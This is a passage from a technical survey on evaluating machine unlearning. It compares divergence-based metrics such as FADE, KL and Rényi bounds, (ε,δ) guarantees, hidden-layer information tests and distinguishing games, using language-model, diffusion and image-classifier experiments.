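Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show how much forget quality depends on the chosen answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and ran gradient ascent on the 1% forget set. The logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, which looks like progress. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, it was −31.05, and the model still recited some of those answers word for word. (They describe these as base-10 logarithms, but the lowest possible value with 40 questions is about −22.7, so they may be natural logarithms.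 Either way, −5.03 is still a failure at the usual 0.05 threshold.)

Their alternative, FADE, short for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, has the models write the answers. For each question, the evaluator draws 100 answers from the retain-only model and 100 from the unlearned one, and calculates the probability of every answer under both models:

FADE = E_R[ln(R(y)/U(y))] + E_U[ln(U(y)/R(y))] = KL(R‖U) + KL(U‖R).

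This is a symmetrised KL divergence, the sum of the divergences in the two directions. In the genre example it is 0.695 + 0.419 = 1.11 nats. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it has no upper limit. The evaluator must sample from the models' full distributions, because common shortcuts such as drawing only from the most likely tokens would change the distributions being compared.

The second term catches occasional leaks that KL(R‖U) can miss. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) also describes this weakness of KL(R‖U). Suppose U recites a forgotten passage one time in a hundred and otherwise writes exactly as R does, and that R would produce the passage with probability e⁻²⁰⁰. Then KL(R‖U) is only 0.01 nats, while KL(U‖R) is 1.94. A sampled estimate of KL(U‖R) can still miss the leak, because there is a 37% chance that 100 answers from U contain no recitation, and the estimate would then be close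 to zero.

Sampling noise can make either term negative, so Cho and colleagues take absolute values before adding them. This biases the score upwards when the models are very close. They compute a retrain-to-retrain distance in the same way, from retain-only models with three different seeds.

### What FADE found

Cho and colleagues tested five methods on TOFU, with forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%. None came near the retrain-to-retrain distance. Two preference-based methods, DPO and NPO, often levelled off far above it. Gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, moved further from the reference as unlearning went on. A method based on an inverted hinge loss had nearly perfect forget quality on the 10% task but was still far from retraining as measured by FADE.

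The models' answers to one question, about the profession of an invented author's father, illustrate what went wrong. A retain-only model was not trained on the answer, so it guesses, giving "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30% and "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" about 15%. After gradient ascent, the log probability of the videographer answer is −1,856, and the model writes "narratives" repeatedly. The DPO model's most likely answer is a refusal, which has a log probability of −72 under the retain-only model.

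Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, prove a bound that explains why refusals score badly. If R gives probability ρ to a group of answers and U gives it at most α, with α below ρ, then

KL(R‖U) ≥ ρ ln(ρ/α) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − α)).

Suppose R attempts an answer 95% of the time and U only 1% of the time. The divergence is then at least 4.18 nats, whatever the answers are. An operator may well prefer U's refusals, but retraining would rarely produce them.

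Retain-only models agree only roughly on such guesses, though Cho and colleagues argue that they agree closely. With another seed, the probability of the videographer answer was about 0.2% instead of 30%.

The second experiment used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of images in 50 artistic styles. It tested diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Their exact likelihoods require too much computation, so the evaluator adds the same noise to an image for both models and compares how well each predicts that noise. This approximation assumes that the error in the usual bound on the likelihood is similar for both models, which may not hold if unlearning has damaged one of them.

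Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on all the styles, then removed one style at a time with four methods. The table gives FADE for each:

| Model | Monet | Picasso | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second retain-only model | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| Original, no unlearning | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| SHS | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 |
| ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
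| EDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |

All twelve unlearned models are 1.4 to 4 times as far from the reference as the original model was. Yet on the benchmark's usual measure, a classifier that checks whether the style is gone, ESD scored 100% on every style and EDiff at least 98%. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the retain-only models produced images in a consistent but wrong style, with wavy patterns in brown and blue, while ESD and EDiff produced images with hardly any style.

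The set-up is not ideal, because the retain-only models were trained without any of the three styles, while each unlearned model was meant to lose only one. This probably matters little, since the prompts call for the removed style and the differences in the table are large.

### Later scores against a retain-only model

Cong and colleagues also propose a method, EASE, which estimates how much the forget set contributed to each next-token score and subtracts it during generation. To compare it with retraining, they computed KL(R‖U) on the 5% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B. EASE scored 0.016, against 0.050 and 0.268 for two earlier methods, ULD and SimNPO. These numbers are much smaller than FADE scores because each question contributes only the logarithm of its truth ratio, and the divergence is between the two smoothed distributions of these logarithms. The score therefore depends on the same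 fixed answers as forget quality but, unlike forget quality, measures a distance. The 95% intervals for EASE (0.013 to 0.078) and ULD (0.025 to 0.132) overlap, so the order of those two is uncertain.

A signed difference, unlike a divergence, shows whether a method unlearned too little or too much. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a model favours the correct next token over its closest competitor at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. The paper tests 14 methods on three sizes of Llama 3. In 41 of 42 cases, the unlearned model still favoured the correct token more than the retain-only model did. The exception had lost much of its general ability. Each model's least certain point can fall on a different token, so the comparison is slightly inexact, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

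This is compatible with the finding by Cho and colleagues that unlearned models were far from the reference because they had stopped giving plausible guesses. A model can make every sensible answer very unlikely and still rank the forgotten answer above the others.

### Goals without a retrained reference

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, distinguish between removing particular data and removing everything a model could learn from them. For the first goal, they list KL divergence from an exactly retrained model as a natural measure, but leave it out of their experiments because it takes too much compute for language models. For the second, the retrained model may be the wrong reference. If a publisher wants to remove a model's knowledge of a novel, retraining without the novel still leaves reviews, summaries and fan fiction in the data. R may therefore still be able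 to describe the plot, in which case an unlearned model could match R without meeting the publisher's goal.

One solution is to define the retain set by content. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call a model an oracle if everything directly related to the unwanted capability was filtered out of its pretraining data. They built oracles for small models. In one experiment, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle on the English alone, so the oracle had half as much training. In a second experiment, on arithmetic, they replaced the multiplication and division problems in the oracle's data with more English text. This kept the amount of training equal, but the two models then differed in what was added as well as what was removed.

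Filtering out all the relevant data and pretraining again is rarely feasible at full scale, so evaluators use a target score instead. WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *TULIP* treats accuracy close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, as the sign of successful removal. But a model that had never read the hazardous papers might well beat 25% by using ordinary biology to rule out some options. Reducing an unlearned model's accuracy to 25% could then remove more knowledge than filtering would have.

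RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, has no retrained model either. Vasilev and colleagues plot forgetting against performance on related questions and shade the region where they think a good method should fall. They can tell which method does better, but not how far the best one is from a retrained model.

A different approach is to write down the desired distribution without retraining anything. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, do this for removing concepts from image generators. They look for the distribution closest to the original, as measured by KL(U‖O), among those that show the concept rarely enough. The solution is

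target(x) ∝ O(x) exp(−βE(x)),

where E(x) measures how strongly image x shows the concept and β sets how strictly to suppress it. Suppose that for some prompt 60% of the original model's images are in the unwanted style, 30% are ordinary oil paintings and 10% are photographs. With βE = 3 for the unwanted style and 0 for the rest, the target has 7%, 70% and 23%. Oil paintings remain three times as common as photographs.

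This method has the same form as dividing out a forget set's likelihood, except that the operator chooses the factor instead of the model and the data determining it. George and colleagues use CLIP to score how similar an image is to a short description of the concept, and penalise only images that score above a threshold. When they removed the threshold while erasing the cartoon character Pikachu, accuracy on related concepts fell from 76% to 8%. The target also differs from what retraining would produce, at least if retrained models behave as they did on UnlearnCanvas, where they produced images in a wrong style of their own.

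George and colleagues also report FADE. Their method had the lowest average score across artistic styles, 130, but UCE scored 138 even though it removed the style from only 29% of images. MACE removed the style from all of them but scored 67,370 because it ruined nearly everything else. A low divergence therefore doesn't show that a method removed the concept, which has to be checked directly.

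## What does a small or a large gap prove?

A gap in nats is hard to interpret on its own, but we can convert it into the chance that an observer can tell the unlearned model from the retrained one.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between U and R, draws one outcome from the chosen distribution, and shows it to an observer who knows both. The observer should name whichever distribution makes the outcome more likely. That guess is right with probability ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that U and R give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance:

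TV ≤ √(KL/2).

A gap of 0.05 nats means the TV is at most 0.158, so the observer is right at most 58% of the time. For the 1.01 nats between O and R in the ten-point example, the limit is 86%. The best accuracy the observer can actually achieve there is 77%, by guessing O whenever θ is above 0.74.

A large KL divergence doesn't imply that the observer can reliably tell U from R. If U produces some text one time in ten and R produces it with probability e⁻²⁰⁰, KL(U‖R) is almost 20 nats, but the observer is right only 55% of the time. From 2 nats upwards, Pinsker's upper limit on the observer's accuracy is 100%, so it is uninformative.

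The limit also applies to only one draw. Divergences add up over independent draws, so ten draws at 0.05 nats each raise the limit to 75%, and forty raise it to 100%. For a classifier's predictions, a draw means a class picked at random according to the network's probabilities. Someone who sees the probabilities themselves learns far more. In the earlier bird example, the gap was 0.053 nats, but an observer who knows that the unlearned network gives "cat" 0.901 and the retrained one gives it 0.777 can tell from a single query which network they are querying.

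### Changed predictions

Zheng, Tai and Yeh (2026), in *Designing to Forget*, convert the gap into a number of changed predictions. They average KL(U‖R) over the test images and also count the images on which the two models choose different classes. They prove that

share of changed predictions ≤ (√2/γ) √(average KL),

provided that the retrained model's highest class probability exceeds its second highest by at least γ on every test image. With a lead of 0.5 and an average gap of 0.05 nats, at most 63% of predictions can change.

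The proof starts with a single image. For U to predict a class other than R's top class, its probabilities for those two classes must differ from R's by at least γ in total. By Pinsker's inequality, this requires a divergence of at least γ²/2, which is 0.125 nats when the lead γ is 0.5. Stopping the proof here gives a tighter limit, because at most 40% of the images can reach 0.125 nats if the average is 0.05.

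Real classifiers rarely meet the condition with a useful γ, because one ambiguous image with top probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39 lowers γ to 0.01 for the whole test set. After SalUn, an unlearning method, removed one CIFAR-10 class, the average gap was 0.32 nats. At that gap, both limits allow every prediction to change unless the lead is above 0.8 on every image. In fact, 9.76% of predictions changed. Some of those changes may be due to the random seed, since Zheng and colleagues score the retrained model as zero by definition and do not compare it with a second retrained model.

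A larger gap does not necessarily mean more changed predictions. On ImageNet, SalUn had a gap of 0.42 nats and changed 25.7% of predictions, while deleting examples from a nearest-neighbour classifier gave a gap of 2.54 nats and changed 19.0%. Each was compared with its own retrained version. Nearest-neighbour votes can leave a class with almost no probability, which may explain the large divergence.

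### Rare events and privacy

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when U is far more likely than R to do something rare and harmful. Privacy researchers therefore use a stricter condition. An algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every event E,

U(E) ≤ e^ε R(E) + δ and R(E) ≤ e^ε U(E) + δ.

An event can be any set of possible models, or anything one could compute from a model. The number ε limits how much more likely an event can be under one distribution than under the other, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, unlearning is exact. The definition is modelled on differential privacy, which compares training with and without one person's data in the same way.

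Suppose the event is that the released model recites a patient's record. The unlearning algorithm produces such a model with probability 0.001, and retraining does so with probability 10⁻⁹. If U and R otherwise agree,

KL(U‖R) = 0.001 ln(10⁶) + 0.999 ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0138 − 0.0010 = 0.013 nats.

An evaluator would probably call this an excellent score, although unlearning has made the leak a million times more likely. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the algorithm satisfies the definition only if ε is at least 13.8.

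The low divergence still implies that an event with probability 10⁻⁹ under retraining can happen at most about once in a thousand unlearning runs. That may reassure an operator who unlearns once, but if a thousand hospitals used the algorithm, about one of them could release a model that leaks.

A guarantee with δ = 0 limits KL(U‖R) to at most ε, because the divergence is an average of the log ratio of U to R, which never exceeds ε. But if δ is positive, KL(U‖R) can be infinite, because U may give a small probability to an outcome that has zero probability under R.

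### Rényi divergence

Rényi divergence gives more weight to large ratios. For an order α greater than 1, it is

D_α(U‖R) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_R[(U/R)^α].

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL(U‖R), and as α grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. It never decreases as the order rises, a property that the proofs in *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) rely on. For the patient's record, the values are:

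| Order α | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.013 |
| 1.5 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 6.91 |
| 10 | 13.05 |
| Infinite | 13.82 |

*Langevin Unlearning* (2024) gives a formula for converting a Rényi bound into an (ε, δ) guarantee. If the divergence of order α is at most ρ in both directions, then for any δ between 0 and 1 the algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning with

ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

With ρ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives an ε of 11.6 at order 2, 1.4 at order 10 and 0.22 at order 100. A bound at a low order is therefore a weak guarantee. KL has order 1, where the formula divides by zero and so gives no ε.

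Both papers analyse training that adds random noise to its gradient steps, and the noise makes it possible to prove a bound. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) points out that such guarantees assume training has a unique solution or settles into a unique distribution, which may not hold for complex models.

Without a proof, one could estimate Rényi divergence from samples. Georgiev and colleagues mention it as a possible replacement for KL in their margin-based score. But as with FADE, samples can miss a rare failure whichever divergence one estimates. If a failure happens once in a thousand runs, a sample of 100 unlearned networks has a 90% chance of missing it.

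### What the hidden layers still hold

Evaluators usually measure a network's outputs, which can change while most of its weights stay the same. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, built a method that deliberately changes only the last layer of a classifier, training it to copy the original network's outputs with the forgotten class removed. The earlier layers are frozen, so they keep everything they had learned about that class.

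This method, head distillation, removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 in 6.2 seconds, about 30 to 60 times faster than the other five methods tested. It came closest to the retrained network on a membership inference attack and second closest on Jensen-Shannon divergence, at 0.519 against 0.469 for the best method. The experiment shows that a method can rank near the top on outputs without changing the hidden layers. It doesn't show that such a method can match retraining almost perfectly, because neither divergence is small.

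To see what other methods had left behind, Jeon and colleagues froze the hidden layers of each network and trained a new last layer on a random 2% of the original data, or about 1,000 images. They tested each network on new pictures from the forgotten class. The retrained network reached at most 41% accuracy, while SalUn, random labelling and a method called Bad-T all exceeded 82%. Someone with the weights and about a hundred pictures of the forgotten class could therefore recover much of what these methods were supposed to remove.

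They also propose a score, the information difference index (IDI). For each of the later blocks of layers, they estimate the mutual information I between the block's features and a yes-or-no label for whether the image belongs to the forget set. They then compare the totals:

IDI = Σ(I_U − I_R) / Σ(I_O − I_R).

An IDI of 1 means that the hidden layers hold as much of this information as the original's, and 0 means as much as the retrained network's. A negative value means that unlearning removed more than retraining would have. These are some of the results for the single CIFAR-10 class:

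| Network | Test accuracy | IDI |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 95.64% | 0 |
| Head distillation | 95.22% | 1.000 |
| SalUn | 95.42% | 0.936 |
| Random labels | 95.66% | 0.830 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.10% | 0.334 |
| SCRUB | 95.37% | −0.056 |
| COLA | 95.36% | 0.010 |

All of these networks misclassified at least 99.9% of the forgotten images, as the retrained one did, so accuracy barely distinguishes them. COLA is Jeon and colleagues' own method and works directly on the hidden features, so its low IDI is not surprising. The results also depend on the task, as SCRUB's IDI was close to zero here but 0.517 when it had to forget five ImageNet classes.

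An IDI of zero doesn't prove that the weights are free of the forget set's influence either. The index sums differences across blocks, so an excess in one block can cancel a shortfall in another. It also measures only how well the features separate the forget set from the rest of the data, and two networks can have the same separation but differ in other ways.

Outputs can also match on the forgotten images but differ on slightly altered copies. Hsu and colleagues looked for small changes to forgotten CIFAR-10 images after which the unlearned network still recognised the image and the retrained one did not. With changes of size 0.03, more than 7% of the forget set showed this "residual knowledge". Two retrained networks with different seeds would also disagree on some altered images, so we need their rate of disagreement to judge how much of the 7% comes from the forget set.

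### Telling the two models apart

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* turns the comparison into a game of the kind cryptographers use to define secure encryption:

1. An adversary chooses the training data and receives the original model trained on them.
2. The adversary chooses a forget set.
3. A challenger unlearns it from the original, and also retrains a model without it.
4. The adversary receives both models in random order and guesses which is which.

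A method achieves "computational unlearning" if no efficient adversary can distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one noticeably better than chance. The adversary sees the weights in the strong version and can only query the model in the weaker one.

The researchers played the game with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and four published unlearning methods. Their adversary used either a membership inference score or the KL divergence from the original model described earlier. Over 128 trials with random forget sets, it guessed correctly more than 60% of the time at every forget-set size tested, and larger sets made the task easier. When the forget set was a whole class, the adversary was always right.

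One of the four methods, certified deep unlearning, adds noise to the weights. The researchers varied the noise from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the divergence-based adversary won every time. More noise moves the unlearned model further from the original, so at some level between 0.001 and 0.01 its divergence from the original should equal a retrained model's. At that level, the score would be much less useful to the adversary, even though the unlearned model would still be a noisy copy of the original.

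The definition is stricter than requiring a KL divergence of zero. The paper proves that if training is random, no deterministic unlearning method can satisfy it, because the adversary can run the method on the original model and see which of the two candidates matches the result. Suppose training gives a single weight of 1.0 plus random noise, retraining gives 0.5 plus noise from the same distribution, and unlearning subtracts 0.5. Over many seeds, U and R have the same distribution, so KL(U‖R) is zero. But an adversary who saw an original weight of 1.13 knows the unlearned weight is 0.63.

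In this case, the adversary learns which model came from the original but nothing new about the forget set, which it chose itself. Losing the game therefore matters most to an operator who claims to have retrained from scratch. If the danger is that a stranger extracts deleted data from the released model, the definition is stricter than necessary.

### When the deletion changed little

A small gap is also weak evidence if the evaluator couldn't have detected the deletion. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 502 models on two image collections, one of pets and one of aircraft, leaving out a single image each time so that forgetting was certain. They checked whether a membership inference attack could detect each deletion without too many false alarms.

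The attack missed many of the deletions, although every deletion was exact. For 7.8% of the images, it succeeded only when it used more of the network's internal features than the classifier uses. For a picture of a cocker spaniel, it failed with 36 dimensions but succeeded with 256. It never detected the deletion of one picture of a bulldog. Each of these results comes from a single retrained model, so any one of them could be due to chance.

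A test may miss a deletion because the image hardly affected the model or because the evaluator tested the wrong inputs. In both cases the original model would also score well, so the evaluation needs a no-unlearning baseline.

A second experiment shows that an evaluator can miss a deletion by measuring the wrong feature of the outputs. Luo and colleagues trained small models to generate pairs of a colour and a shape, using 16 colours and 16 shapes, with all 256 pairs equally likely. They then retrained without one pair, such as the red circle. Evaluators received 1,020 outputs from each model and had to detect at least 90% of deletions of a given pair, with at most 5% false alarms when any other pair was missing. Using the same outputs, evaluators that counted pairs met this standard for all 256 pairs, while those that counted colours and shapes separately met it for none.

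If the models learn their data perfectly, KL(R‖O) over colour-shape pairs is ln(256/255), or 0.0039 nats per output. Over colours alone it is 0.00012 nats, about 33 times smaller, because removing the red circle only makes red slightly rarer. KL(O‖R) over pairs is infinite because the original model sometimes produces a red circle and the retrained one never does. An evaluator who measured only the divergence over colours would find almost no gap for any method, including one that did nothing.

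### Other causes of a large gap

A large gap can come from something other than the forget set's remaining influence. Four causes have appeared in the experiments and examples so far:

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor posterior approximation | Perfect unlearning scores 3.43 nats against a reference that ignores a correlation between two parameters | Repeat the test on a small model with an exact posterior |
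| Different training recipe | Halving the number of epochs makes a retrained network fail a test of identity with R | Retrain with matched settings |
| General damage | A method ruins predictions on all the data | Measure the gap and the accuracy on retained and test data |
| Too few samples | With ten networks of each kind, perfect unlearning can have a 95th-percentile KLoM of 1.80 | Measure the retrain-to-retrain distance with the same number of networks |

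Zheng and colleagues report an extreme case of general damage. They used a method based on influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects the weights, to make a network forget five of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The network's average gap on test images was 424.85 nats. It classified 20% of the test images correctly, about the same as guessing among the five remaining classes, while the retrained network classified 96% correctly. Yet it misclassified every forgotten image, as the retrained network did, so its unlearning was perfect when judged by accuracy on the forget set.

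Gradient ascent had a similar effect in the colour-shape experiment. It almost eliminated the requested pair, but it distorted the probabilities of the other pairs so much that the evaluator also reported deletions of pairs the model was meant to keep.

The verdict can depend on the number of samples, even when the models stay the same. Luo and colleagues simulated an evaluator that they knew met their standard for all 256 pairs, and asked how many trials they needed to confirm this with statistical confidence. With 512 trials per deletion, they could confirm it for none of the pairs, with 2,048 for about 70%, and with 4,096 for all of them.

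Comparing the gap on the forget set with the gap on comparable test images helps narrow down the cause. If the gap is much larger on the forget set, leftover influence is a plausible cause, though a method that overshoots can produce the same pattern. If the gap is about the same everywhere, damage to the model or a mismatch in training is more likely.

### Is unlearning a property of the algorithm or of the model?

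Georgiev and colleagues define both exact and (ε, δ)-unlearning as conditions on the distribution of models that an algorithm produces. On this view, asking whether a particular model has unlearned something makes no sense, because different procedures can produce the same model. In the ten-point example, θ = 0.74 has the same probability density under O and R, so we can't tell from the value alone whether the two deleted measurements influenced it.

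Research on forgeability makes the same point about neural networks. *Gradients Look Alike* (2023) describes forgeability as a way for a trainer to claim that a model came from a dataset it was never trained on. According to *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, a trainer can order the retained examples so that training on them leads to the same weights as training with the forget set. An auditor who sees only the weights then can't tell whether the forget set was used, and has to examine the procedure instead.

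A claim about an algorithm also has to specify which deletions it covers. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines Rényi unlearning for one fixed training set and forget set, and separately as a guarantee for all training sets and forget sets. Most published KL scores are evidence only for the few forget sets the researchers tried. In the main colour-shape comparison, the best approximate method met the standard for 98% of requests when there were 16 pairs, but the best one met it for only 17% when there were 256.

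The counterargument is that users receive only one model. If that model recites a patient's record, the record is exposed even if the algorithm usually produces models that don't recite it. An average over seeds can hide such failures, as in the earlier example where one unlearning run in ten fails completely. Jose and Simeone's stricter condition addresses part of this problem by requiring the bound to hold for every original model the operator might start from, but it still averages over any randomness in the unlearning.

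Tests on a single model, such as training a new last layer or prompting for the deleted record, can reveal a failure in the copy an operator is about to release, but passing them doesn't prove that the copy has no other failures. A bound on the algorithm also covers failures that nobody thought to test for, but it only limits how often they occur. An operator who has only a low average KL still needs to test the model that users will receive.
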